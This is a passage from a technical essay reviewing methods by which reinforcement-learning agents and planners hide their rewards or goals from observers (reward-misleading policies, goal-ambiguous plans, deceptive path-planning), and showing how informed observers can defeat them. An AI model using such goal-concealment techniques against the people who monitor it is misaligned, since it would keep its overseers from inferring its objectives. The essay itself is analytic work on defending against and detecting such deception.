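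This is a worst case, and I don't expect it to protect the rangers much. The terms in $f$ cancel only at the correct discount factor. At any other, they leave a remainder, which can be huge because $f$ can be huge. If the poachers know that every place has a moderate value, they can rule out most such reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem.

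The proof assumes that the observer knows the true occupancy measure, but a finite number of patrols can only provide an estimate. Small errors in that estimate matter most when the policy is close to uniform, and a low minimum pushes MEIR towards such policies. At a scale of 0.01, the rangers' three probabilities would all lie within 0.004 of one another, and reversing the rewards would only reverse their order, so a slight miscount could reverse the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can rule out such reversals.

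Chirra and colleagues do offer a bound for finite data, but it is of little use. It makes the observer's probability of failure roughly proportional to

$$e^{|\Pi| - n\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\epsilon$ the tolerated error and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies. They define $\Pi$ as the set of all stochastic policies, which is infinite. Even if it contained only deterministic policies, an environment with 28 states and two actions would have 268 million of them, and the bound would mean nothing until the observer had seen at least that many demonstrations. Better bounds exist for narrower cases. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, for instance, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

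### An observer with ten demonstrations

The better evidence about short observation is an experiment in which Chirra and colleagues gave the observer only ten demonstrations. They used three kinds of environment:

- In the cyber security environment, an administrator keeps switching between 25 configurations of a computer network. A configuration is worth more if a simulated attacker compromised fewer machines in it.
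- Frozen Lake is a slippery five-by-five grid. Each hole traps the agent and costs it one unit of reward per step, while every other cell has a random value between 0 and 1.
- The third kind consists of randomly generated MDPs with 28 to 40 states.

The observer used IQ-Learn, a variant of maximum causal entropy IRL that works well with few demonstrations, to recover a reward function from ten demonstrations by the agent. Chirra and colleagues then computed the best policy for that function and measured how much real reward it earned. It earned almost as much as the truly optimal policy, even when $E_{\min}$ was very low and the agent itself was earning little.

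This test is easier than recovering the full ranking, since the observer only has to get the best policy approximately right. The grid was also small, because IQ-Learn takes a long time to run. In a separate test with the true occupancy measure, Chirra and colleagues compared the recovered and real reward functions directly. They used ordinary correlation and the *EPIC distance*, a measure from 0 to 1 that is meant to ignore differences in scale and the terms in $f$.

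| Environment | Correlation with the real reward | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 | 0.70 |

(Four Rooms is a grid divided by walls, in which some rooms are worth more than others.)

The lower rows seem to be evidence against the theorem. A low correlation is compatible with a perfect ranking, because the terms in $f$ change individual rewards, but the EPIC distances are harder to reconcile with the theorem. I suspect that in the larger grids the IRL software stopped short of the exact solution that the proof assumes. If so, the rangers should not rely on the attack failing, since a poacher could use a better solver.

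The cyber security result may have a different cause. In that problem, the reward also depends on a protection level, which the administrator does not control when choosing a configuration. Moving reward between the protection levels of one configuration, while keeping that configuration's average reward the same, may therefore change no decision. Skalse and Abate list this kind of redistribution among the changes that preserve the ranking of policies. An observer cannot detect such a change from behaviour, whether or not the agent tries to hide anything.

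The observer in these experiments used off-the-shelf methods and didn't need to allow for deception, because the standard IRL model already assumes the kind of noisy optimality that MEIR produces. Knowing about the defence adds only a little. A poacher who knows that the quarry is worthless can already tell that the waterhole is worth twice as much as the ridge. If they also know that the rangers require an average reward of 0.66, they can work out that the scale is 1, so the waterhole is worth 1 and the ridge 0.5.

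## Correcting for behaviour designed to mislead

Chirra and colleagues designed the *Max Misinformation* algorithm (MM) to replace MEIR. Unlike MEIR, which is a form of dissimulation, MM is a form of simulation. It deliberately violates standard IRL's assumption of noisy optimality by sending the agent to places that an honest agent would avoid, so that an observer will mistake them for valuable ones.

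The agent needs a second reward function, the *anti-reward* $r^-$, which is high for behaviour that differs from the optimal policy. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\ \ge\ E_{\min}.$$

The minimum $E_{\min}$ is the *reward floor*. As in MEIR, the constraint can be replaced by a weight on the reward, so for some multiplier $\lambda^*$ the solution maximises the expected total of $\lambda^* r + r^-$. The agent pursues only the anti-reward when $\lambda^*$ is near zero and behaves honestly when $\lambda^*$ is very large. If the agent knows how its actions change the state, it can solve the problem as a linear program over occupancy measures. Otherwise it can learn by trial and error, adjusting $\lambda$ until its policy meets the floor.

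### Building the anti-reward

One way to build an anti-reward is to compare occupancy measures. The agent computes the occupancy measure $\rho^*$ of its optimal policy and an initial one, $\rho^-$, from random behaviour. It then chooses the anti-reward that best separates the two. For one measure of distance, this is the ratio $\rho^-/\rho^*$, which is large wherever a random walker goes more often than an optimal agent. The agent finds the best policy for this anti-reward, replaces $\rho^-$ with that policy's occupancy measure, and repeats. Different initial choices of $\rho^-$ can lead to different decoys, because many regions lie far from the optimal routes.

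The other way uses the probabilities of the optimal policy directly:

$$r^-(s,a) = -\log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

An action the optimal policy rarely takes gets a high anti-reward. The logarithm would be infinite for actions the policy never takes, so Chirra and colleagues suggest using a nearly optimal policy, trained with a small entropy bonus. In their example, an agent chooses between three destinations worth 1, 2 and 3. The nearly optimal policy picks them with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.12 and 0.87, and the anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15.

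These anti-rewards equal 6.15 minus twice the reward. The same thing happens in larger environments. For an agent with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, $\log \pi^*$ is the real reward divided by $\alpha$, apart from the bonuses and penalties that cancel along every route. If the agent uses the same discount factor throughout, every policy $\pi$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-] = c - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r],$$

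with the same constant $c$. Maximising this anti-reward means earning as little as the floor allows, and every policy that earns exactly the floor is an equally good solution. With a floor of 2, the agent in the example could always go to the middle destination, or it could split its journeys evenly between the best and the worst. An observer would draw quite different conclusions from these two policies. Chirra and colleagues write that $\lambda^*$ determines the policy uniquely, but here the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

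### Results against standard IRL

Chirra and colleagues compared MM with a method from *differential privacy*, a framework that adds noise to a computation so that small changes in its input are hard to detect in its output. The method, *deep Q-learning with functional noise* (DQFN), adds noise to the agent's Q-function, so reward functions whose entries differ only slightly lead to much the same behaviour.

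They argue that this guarantee does not fit the problem because an observer needs only the ranking of policies, not the exact entries. DQFN also does not guarantee a minimum reward. In the Four Rooms environment, its reward varied widely between runs with the same amount of noise, so a user would have to search for a suitable setting.

In the comparison, the observer had the agent's true occupancy measure and used maximum causal entropy IRL. Each cell of the table gives the correlation and then the EPIC distance between the recovered and real rewards. A low correlation and a high distance mean better protection.

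| Environment | DQFN | MM, from the optimal policy's probabilities | MM, from occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.31, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.58 | 0.67, 0.39 |
| Four Rooms | 0.09, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.22, 0.62 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.11, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.57 |

The better version of MM is practically tied with DQFN on random MDPs and slightly ahead in the two grids. The version built from occupancy measures does worse than DQFN everywhere. Chirra and colleagues averaged these figures over five runs and give no error bars. In a separate comparison with MEIR, the better version of MM had a correlation of 0.58 on random MDPs, rather than the 0.30 in this table. That discrepancy is much larger than any gap between this version and DQFN, so the table is weak evidence that MM hides rewards better, and the floor is a more convincing advantage of MM.

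MM has a much clearer lead over MEIR. The correlation was 0.58 with MM and 0.98 with MEIR on random MDPs, 0.17 and 0.90 on the smaller Frozen Lake grid, and 0.05 and 0.77 in the smaller Four Rooms environment. MM also protected the reward better when the observer had only ten demonstrations. MEIR did better only in the cyber security environment, with a lower correlation (0.09 against 0.22) and a higher EPIC distance (0.70 against 0.67), although Chirra and colleagues write that MM did better in every environment. They also tried eight anti-rewards based on occupancy measures, and none was the best everywhere.

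### Two observers who expect decoys

None of these observers allows for deception. Chirra and colleagues also built two that do. Both assume that an MM agent visits some places for their value and others to mislead. They group the agent's visits into clusters and run IRL on only one of them. One observer uses a cluster chosen at random, and the other uses the cluster the agent visits most.

Chirra and colleagues tested the random choice on random MDPs and the cyber security environment, and the most visited cluster on Four Rooms and Frozen Lake. Both observers recovered worse reward functions than ordinary IRL did. They conclude that MM is robust against observers who know about the deception, and that ordinary IRL is the observer's dominant strategy.

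The conclusion does not follow, because these observers use very little of what an informed observer knows. They assume some visits are decoys but have no good way to tell which. They ignore the anti-reward, the floor and the algorithm that combines them, and they discard most of the data. Their poor results indicate bad design, since an informed observer could always use ordinary IRL instead.

Chirra and colleagues also defend ordinary IRL by arguing that an observer who explains the demonstrations well is guaranteed at least the reward floor. This holds for an observer who copies the agent's policy, because the copy earns whatever the agent earns, but the guarantee leaves open whether the observer could do better.

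### Simulating the defence

An informed observer can use MM as the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate describe IRL as inverting a model that turns a reward function into a policy, and under this description the model need not be a form of optimality. For each candidate reward function, the observer builds the anti-reward, solves the MM problem with the known floor, and compares the resulting policy with the observed behaviour. The observer then keeps the candidates whose policies reproduce that behaviour.

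In the rangers' case, suppose a waterhole is worth 1, a ridge 0.5 and a quarry 0. The poachers know these three values but not which place has which. The rangers use an anti-reward of 1 for whichever place is worst and 0 for the other two, with a floor of 0.3. They could reach the floor by spending 60 per cent of their mornings on the ridge or 30 per cent at the waterhole. The waterhole leaves more mornings for the quarry, so under MM they spend 30 per cent of their mornings at the waterhole and 70 per cent at the quarry.

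A naive observer ranks the quarry best, the waterhole second and the ridge worst. The observer who keeps the most visited cluster also chooses the quarry, and the one who picks a cluster at random is correct about half the time.

For an informed observer there are only six candidates to check:

| Value of waterhole, ridge, quarry | Visits with a floor of 0.3 (%) | Visits with a floor of 0.7 (%) |
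|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 30, 0, 70 | 70, 0, 30 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 30, 70, 0 | 70, 30, 0 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 30, 70 | 0, 70, 30 |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 0, 70, 30 | 0, 30, 70 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 70, 30, 0 | 30, 70, 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 70, 0, 30 | 30, 0, 70 |

With a floor of 0.3, only the true values produce the percentages 30, 0 and 70. The poachers only have to notice which two places the rangers visit and which of the two they visit more often, without measuring the percentages precisely. After 21 mornings they would get the whole ranking right about 97 per cent of the time.

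MM still hides part of the reward from this observer. Suppose the poachers know only that the best place is worth 1 and the worst 0. The rangers would behave the same way whether the ridge was worth 0.1 or 0.9, because the waterhole is always the most efficient way to reach the floor. The poachers therefore learn only that the ridge's value is somewhere between 0 and 1. Under MEIR, they could have worked out that it was exactly halfway.

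Checking every candidate soon becomes impossible as problems grow. If each cell of a five-by-five grid could have one of three values, there would be about 850 billion reward functions. An observer with the code could instead draw many reward functions at random, run the defence on each, and train a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour. Chirra and colleagues did not test such an observer, and they leave "Deceptive IRL" to further research.

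Chirra and colleagues propose adding randomness to MM to make the agent's next action harder to predict. One version computes several anti-rewards from different starting points and draws one of the resulting policies for each episode. Another chooses actions with probabilities based on their Q-values, which can take the agent slightly below its floor. An informed observer can still simulate the distribution of behaviour for each candidate reward. Whether this identifies the secret depends on how different those distributions are.

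### If the observer does not know the floor

In the table, the observed visits of 30, 0 and 70 per cent match the true values if the floor is 0.3, and the exact reverse if it is 0.7. A poacher who finds both floors equally plausible can identify the ridge as the middle place, but can't tell which of the other two is best. Watching for longer doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same visits.

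A poacher might try to judge which floor is more plausible. A floor of 0.3 seems strangely low, since random patrols would earn 0.5. If the poacher gives the higher floor a probability of 0.8, they will also believe with probability 0.8 that the quarry is the best place. The deception then works because the rangers give up more reward for it than the poacher thinks reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is very general. They study people who depart from rationality in unknown ways. They divide behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy, so the observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For example, the planner might ignore the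 reward and always produce the observed policy.

Every explanation also has a counterpart that attributes the opposite preferences to the agent but produces exactly the same policy. If we define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, the counterpart of $(p, R)$ is $(-p, -R)$. The two explanations of the rangers' behaviour have the same structure, since one reverses the values of the places and compensates by changing the planner's floor.

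Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. The reversed pair needs a program about as long as the original's, because it only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the reasonable one. Unlike the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, this ambiguity does not necessarily go away when the observer watches the agent in more environments.

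An informed observer avoids the problem by knowing the planner, and in the rangers' case rough knowledge is enough. A poacher who guesses a floor of 0.2 or 0.4 will not predict the visits exactly, but the closest match still has the right ranking. The ranking is right for any guess below 0.5 and reversed for any guess above it.

A poacher can also work out the floor from a single outside fact. If they walk to the quarry and find no animals, the floor must be 0.3 and the waterhole must be the best place. The floor is therefore hard to keep secret, even if the rangers can easily change it.

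The rangers could do better by tossing a fair coin each season to choose between floors of 0.3 and 0.7. Even a poacher who knew about the coin could never learn from the patrols whether the waterhole or the quarry was better, because the distribution of visits would be the same in either case. This is called pooling. The rangers would earn an average of 0.5, the same as if they patrolled at random.

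### Which wrong models still work

An observer with a wrong behavioural model can still reach the right conclusion. For the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors are harmless. The observer still recovers the right optimal policies as long as the optimal actions are the most probable in every state, however the agent distributes the remaining probability.

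With a floor of 0.7, the rangers go to the waterhole on 70 per cent of mornings and to the quarry on the other 30. A naive observer with the Boltzmann-rational model would correctly pick the waterhole as the best place and get only the other two in the wrong order. With a floor of 0.3, the rangers go most often to the quarry, which is the worst place, so the condition fails and the observer picks the quarry. To hide the best place from this observer, the rangers would need a floor below 0.5 and would earn less than by patrolling at random.

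The rangers would lose much less reward with a different decoy. If the anti-reward favoured the second-best place and the floor were 0.74, then under MM the rangers would go to the ridge on 52 per cent of mornings and to the waterhole on 48 per cent. The naive observer would pick the ridge, while the rangers would keep almost three quarters of the available reward. An informed observer could reverse this deception as easily as the earlier one, since the most visited place would always be the second best.

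The theorem assumes that every action has some chance of occurring, but MM never sends the rangers to one of the three places. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as very unlikely rather than impossible. An observer who assumes strict optimality has a bigger problem, because that model is not robust to any misspecification. This observer would have to conclude that the waterhole and the quarry are equally valuable if the rangers divided their time between them.

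Recovering the full ranking is harder. As with the causal entropy model, the observer can be wrong only about the weight, here $\beta$, without harming the result. MM needs to violate these conditions to mislead a naive observer, but doing so gives no protection against an observer whose model is MM.

### The observers behind other defences

Other defences against inference also assume an observer who does not correct for them. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, add a deception term to the agent's objective, with a weight $\beta$ that sets its strength. They define three kinds of deception:

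- *Diversionary* deception rewards the agent for moving its occupancy measure away from the optimal one, so that the observer reaches any wrong conclusion.
- *Targeted* deception penalises distance from a false occupancy measure that the designer chooses, to suggest a particular wrong goal.
- *Equivocal* deception penalises any difference between the number of visits to the real goals and to chosen decoys.

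They prove that the largest possible loss of reward grows in proportion to $\beta$. They also test the methods on a simulated network of five machines. Each machine can be in a normal, targeted, exploited or breached state, and the defender can wait, defend a machine or reset it. In one scenario only one machine is real, and the others are decoys with rewards one hundredth as large. The observer watches 500 trajectories of 500 steps, infers the rewards, and attacks the machine that seems most important. The results below are for an observer who uses a neural network for IRL, over 100 runs.

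| Deception | Weight $\beta$ | Attacks on the real machine | Reward kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 98.04 |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.95 |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 99.99 |

Without deception, the observer found the real machine in 99 or 100 runs out of 100. The defender probably loses so little reward through deception because the decoys' rewards are so small that it can make the decoys behave almost arbitrarily. Park rangers have no such low-value decoys.

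More deception sometimes gave worse protection. With diversionary deception, the observer attacked the real machine in none of the runs at a weight of 0.4, but in 42 runs at a weight of 0.9. Random guessing would find the real machine in about 20 runs.

An observer can also exploit the perfect scores. One who knows that IRL always points to a decoy at the chosen setting can rule out that machine, and a guess among the other four is right a quarter of the time. The observer can learn more by simulating the defence five times, once for each machine that might be real. Equivocal deception looks the hardest to reverse, because it tries to make two machines look alike. But it matches only the number of visits to goal states, so the defender may still respond differently to an attack on one machine than to an attack on the other. Kim and colleagues leave the study of observers who expect deception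 and react to it for future work.

To keep the policy itself secret, the designer can train the agent against a model that tries to imitate it. In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) fit a simple model, the *surrogate*, to some of the agent's states and actions after every episode, then test how well it predicts the agent's actions in the remaining states. The agent's reward falls as these predictions become more accurate, and a weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between deception and the task.

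Shymanski and colleagues tested the method in a grid where an opponent places obstacles in the agent's way, and in a pursuit game where the agent is a minnow avoiding a shark. A weight of 0.8 in the grid and 0.5 in the pursuit game gave the best compromise between success and unpredictability. The trained minnow approached the shark, then curved away before heading for the opposite wall. They also added random noise to an ordinary agent until its actions had the same average entropy as the deceptive agent's. The noisy agent was still easier to predict, so the deceptive agent had learned more than to act randomly.

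The surrogate in the grid is a decision tree that applies at most three yes-or-no tests before it predicts a move, so it can divide all situations into no more than eight groups. In the pursuit game, the tree applies up to seven tests. An agent can defeat such a model just by following rules too complicated for it. An informed observer would know that the policy in the grid is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and could train a network of the same kind on many episodes. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that deeper or adaptive surrogates could change the results substantially. They expect their agents to be more robust than ordinary ones against opponents who learn, but have not tested this.

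*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) has the most active observer in this group. In the paper's main example, the agent is a radar and the observer is its target. The target sends interference, the radar responds with the waveform that gives the clearest signal within its power budget, and the target tries to work out the budget from the responses. The observer therefore controls the objective that the agent maximises, while the agent tries to keep its constraint secret.

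In round $k$ the observer sets a utility function $u_k$, and an honest agent chooses the response $x_k$ that maximises it subject to $g(x) \le \gamma_k$. Here $g$ measures the cost of a response and $\gamma_k$ is the limit. The observer looks for costs $\bar g_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ that satisfy

$$\bar g_j - \bar g_k \ \ge\ \lambda_k\big(u_k(x_j) - u_k(x_k)\big)$$

for every pair of rounds $j$ and $k$. The idea comes from the economics of consumer choice. If the agent would have been better off in round $k$ with the response it gave in round $j$, then that response must have been too expensive. The margin by which a budget satisfies these inequalities indicates how much confidence the observer should have in it.

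To hide its budget, the agent changes its limits and responds optimally to the new ones. It makes the smallest changes that reduce the true budget's margin by a chosen fraction. In a simulation with 100 rounds, where the agent was a radar, it had to change its limits more as this fraction grew.

The altered responses still maximise the observer's utility functions under the same cost function $g$, but with false limits. The observer's test already allows a different limit in every round, so the true cost function still passes, though by a smaller margin. An observer who knows the method can stop favouring candidate budgets with large margins and instead simulate the masking for each candidate, including those that only just pass. They can also choose new utility functions to separate the remaining candidates. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest extending their work to observers who know about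 the masking and to utility functions designed to defeat it.

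## Plans that stay the same whatever the goal

An observer who simulates a defence for every candidate secret learns nothing if all the simulations produce the same behaviour. Researchers in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, have tried to build planners that produce the same behaviour for every candidate goal.

Work on these plans usually assumes that the observer sees only part of what the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of an agent managing a port where the observer has informants. The informants can report that a crate was loaded onto a ship or that new cargo arrived, but not which crates were involved. Because the observer knows what the port held at the start, it can identify the sensitive crate if the agent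 loads it before any cargo arrives. It can't if the cargo arrives first, although the agent does the same work in either order.

A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the real goal and the observer, after receiving all the reports, must still consider at least $k$ candidate goals possible. A goal counts as possible if some sequence of actions would have achieved it and produced the same reports.

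### The rerunning attack

This definition doesn't account for how the planner chooses among the plans that would work. Suppose the agent wants to load a red, a blue or a green crate. To hide which one, its planner makes it wait for one delivery if the real goal is the red crate, two for the blue and three for the green. Any crate could be loaded after any number of deliveries, so all three plans are 3-ambiguous. But an observer with a copy of the planner can run it once with each crate as the real goal and see which run matches the reports, so if the reports show two deliveries, the observer can tell that the goal is the blue crate.

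An earlier version of the same paper, by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), describes a planner with this weakness and notes that the planner hides the goal only from observers who have no access to the computation. The paper suggests that random noise in the search could stop the attack, but noise alone may not be enough, since an observer can simulate a noisy planner too.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a planner *secure* if it produces the same observations whatever goal it is given. The equivalent condition for a randomised planner is pooling, which means that each sequence of observations has the same probability under every goal. That probability then cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the observations don't change the observer's belief about the goal.

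### Planning for a goal drawn at random

The 2019 version repairs the planner in four steps:

1. Draw $k$ candidate goals at random, always including the real one.
2. Draw one of these $k$ goals at random and run the planner as if it were the real goal.
3. Keep the observations that the resulting plan would produce, and discard the plan itself.
4. Among all the plans that would produce the same observations, find one that achieves the real goal, and carry it out.

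For example, the planner might draw the blue crate and decide to wait for two deliveries. The agent then waits for two deliveries and loads the red crate. An observer who reruns the planner will correctly conclude that it planned for the blue crate. But the planner was equally likely to draw the blue crate whichever of the $k$ crates was real. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the real goal with probability at most $1/k$.

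They tested the planner on standard problems such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, with five candidate goals and $k = 3$. The observer saw only the type of each action, for instance that the agent had stacked a block but not which one. The plans were on average 21 to 28 per cent longer than the shortest ones. Planning also took much longer, averaging 197 seconds instead of one on the block problems. These averages leave out 25 of the 150 problems, on which the programs ran out of time. The experiments did not include an attacker, so only the proof supports the claim of security.

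### What the proof takes for granted

The bound of $1/k$ holds only if the observer considers all $k$ goals equally likely beforehand. Suppose a convoy goes to the north bridge on 70 per cent of its journeys, to the south bridge on 20 per cent and to a ford on 10 per cent. If it behaves identically on all of them, the pooling is perfect and the observer learns nothing from watching, but a guess of the north bridge is still right 70 per cent of the time. In the main theorem of *Delay-Predictability Tradeoffs in Reaching a Secret Goal* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2017), the observer's chance of success is at least the probability of the most likely goal, whatever the agent does.

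Pooling fewer goals can weaken the defence. With $k = 2$, the planner would pair the real destination with one of the other two at random. An observer who can tell which two goals are paired should guess the more likely one. That guess is right on every journey to the north bridge and on the half of the southern journeys that the planner pairs with the ford, so it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

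Even equal probabilities do not guarantee the bound. If no suitable plan exists for the chosen group of goals, the planner tries another group that includes the real one. Suppose there are four equally likely goals and $k = 2$. One goal is so unusual that it can be paired with only one other, while that partner can be paired with any of the other three. The planner always ends up with this pair when the unusual goal is the real one, but only a third of the time when its partner is. An observer who recognises the pair should therefore give the unusual goal a probability of three quarters rather than one half.

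Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, restate the result with the added condition that the goals are independent. The condition matters because goals in this kind of planning are lists of facts, which can overlap. If the possible goals are to load only the red crate, the red and blue crates, or the red and green crates, the observer cannot tell which goal is real but knows that the red crate is aboard, which may be all a thief needs to know.

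The proof also requires the random numbers used to draw the group to stay private. An observer who knows them can work out which group the planner would have formed for each possible real goal, and rule out the goals that would have led to a different group. The planner can safely announce which goal it planned for, because the draw of that goal does not depend on the real goal.

A designer could avoid both this problem and the one with the unusual goal by dividing the candidates into fixed groups in advance and always planning for the first goal in the group that contains the real one. If every group has a workable plan, the planner needs no randomness. The groups could be public, and because they never change, they avoid the weakness of a decoy list that changes daily.

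### The last deceptive point

The observer at the port never sees which crate is on the ship, so the plan can look the same for every goal until it is complete. A convoy in full view reveals its destination when it stops. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an agent can usually hide its goal fully only during the first part of a plan.

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, define the *last deceptive point* of a route as the last point where the observer does not consider the real destination more likely than every other. Their naive observer uses only the agent's starting point and current position. For each destination, it takes the shortest distance there from the current position and subtracts the shortest distance there from the start. The lower the result, the more likely it considers the destination.

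Let $a$ be the distance from the start to the real destination, $b$ the distance from the start to a decoy, and $c$ the distance between the two destinations. Somewhere on the shortest route between them is a tipping point where both look equally likely. If it lies at a distance $\beta$ from the real destination, then

$$\beta - a = (c - \beta) - b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{c + a - b}{2}.$$

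With several decoys, the smallest such value gives a radius around the real destination. Inside it, the naive observer always favours the real destination, so further detours add steps without deceiving the observer. Masters and Sardina therefore judge a route by how close its last deceptive point is to the destination. A convoy does not improve its route by this measure if it spends longer circling a decoy.

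On 50 problems using maps from computer games, honest routes had an average length of 216. Going to a decoy before the real destination raised the average to 375. The shortest route that stayed deceptive all the way to the radius averaged only 249. A simpler strategy, which took the shortest route to the tipping point and then went to the real destination, averaged 245 but deceived the observer in only 62 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on how far along the route the deception was checked.

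### Two bridges and a lake

That order can reverse against an informed observer. For example, suppose a convoy starts in the middle of the bottom row of a seven-by-seven grid, with a bridge in each top corner. A lake fills the three middle columns of the fourth, fifth and sixth rows from the bottom. The convoy moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and always drives up to the lake before turning. It is equally likely to be heading for either bridge, and the observer knows which route it would take to each.

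| Routes | Length to west bridge | Length to east bridge | Steps left when the observer can tell (west, east) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, forking south of the lake | 9 | 9 | 6, 6 |
| Shared round the west side, forking at the lake's north-west corner | 9 | 13 | 0, 4 |
| Shared round the west side, forking midway between the bridges | 13 | 13 | 2, 2 |
| Round the side of the wrong bridge, then back | 13 | 13 | 10, 10 |

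The shortest routes share only two steps. For them to share more, the convoy has to go round the same side of the lake whichever bridge it is heading for, which adds four steps to at least one route. If it does this all the way to the midpoint, the observer's guess stays at 50 per cent until the convoy is almost there.

The last row is the route that Masters and Sardina's best strategy would choose. It keeps a naive observer wrong until the midpoint. An informed observer knows that a convoy going west wants the east bridge, and so identifies the destination with ten steps to go, compared with six for an honest convoy. Their simpler strategy heads for the tipping point, which is the midpoint for both bridges. If the planner breaks ties between equally short routes the same way each time, this strategy produces the third row. It does worse against a naive observer, who is right half the time,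 but much better against an informed one.

Splitting the routes beyond the midpoint doesn't help. If they shared one more step to the east, the observer would get less warning of a trip to the east bridge but more warning of a trip to the west bridge, and the western route would be two steps longer.

Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, prove a general version of this limit. Their method plans the routes to all destinations together and assumes that the observer knows all the routes. For each route, they measure how far the agent still has to go when only one destination remains possible, and they take the largest of these distances. It cannot fall below a minimum set by the map and the positions of the destinations, however long the routes are. In the grid, the minimum is two steps.

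The extra distance needed to reduce the warning can change abruptly. If the convoy can tolerate giving six steps of warning in the worst case, it needs no detour. To reduce that to five, it must allow a journey of up to 13 steps, but the same limit also lets it reduce the warning to two. Bernardini and colleagues saw similar jumps in their experiments, which included a map of Shanghai, because a small change in the permitted distance can make a much better fork available.

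A destination far from all the others has to be hidden differently. Their method sends some journeys to other destinations past it first, so that an agent approaching it might still be going elsewhere. Like $k$-ambiguity, this guarantees only that a second destination remains possible, and the observer can still learn from the probabilities. Suppose there are three equally likely destinations, one of them remote, and the agent passes the remote one on half of its journeys to each of the other two. When the observer sees the agent heading that way, the probability that it is going to the remote destination rises from one third to one half.

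Arriving at the goal reveals less if the agent doesn't have to stop there. Tsitsiklis and Xu study an observer who knows the agent's strategy and sees every move, but has only one guess and must make it by the time the agent reaches the goal. If every place is one step from every other, the agent can choose $k$ places, including the goal, and visit them in random order. When all goals are equally likely, the observer guesses correctly with probability $1/k$, even if the agent reveals which places it chose. With ten places, the observer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the agent takes about five steps on average to reach its goal. *On the Transit Obfuscation Problem* (2024) applies the same idea to an agent whose final destination isn't secret but who must pass through a particular point on the way. It proposes planners that guarantee a chosen level of anonymity for that point,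 even against an observer who knows the whole algorithm.

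## Bounds that hold for every observer

An agent that would lose too much reward by behaving identically under every secret can still limit how much its behaviour reveals, which information theory measures in bits. The resulting bounds apply to every observer, including those who know the defence and those who use methods nobody has invented yet.

### A policy as a noisy channel

In engineering, a *channel* is anything that turns a message $g$ into a signal $o$ with probability $P(o \mid g)$. A deceptive agent is a channel whose message is the secret and whose signal is the agent's behaviour. The noise comes from the agent's private random draws and from chance events in the environment. An informed observer knows all the probabilities $P(o \mid g)$ but not the message.

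Before watching, the observer's uncertainty about the secret $G$ is its entropy $H(G)$. After seeing behaviour $o$, the observer uses Bayes' rule to form a new belief, which has an entropy of its own. The *conditional entropy* is the average of that entropy over all the behaviours the agent might show:

$$H(G \mid O) = \sum_o P(o) \sum_g P(g \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{P(g \mid o)}.$$

The leakage is the difference between the two, which information theorists call the *mutual information*:

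$$I(G;O) = H(G) - H(G \mid O).$$

The ambiguity model also keeps the entropy of a belief high, but it uses the belief of an imagined observer who suspects nothing. In the formula above, $P(g \mid o)$ is instead the correct belief given how the defence works.

The two come apart for the convoy that is equally likely to be heading for either bridge and sometimes feints.

| Journeys with a feint (%) | Naive ambusher is right (%) | Informed ambusher is right (%) | Leakage (bits) |
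|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 25 | 75 | 75 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The naive ambusher does worse the more often the convoy feints. What the informed ambusher learns depends only on how far the feint rate is from 50 per cent, so a convoy that always feints reveals as much as one that never does.

### Processing adds no information

Whatever an observer does with the behaviour, the result is some guess $\hat G$. The *data-processing inequality* limits how much the guess can contain:

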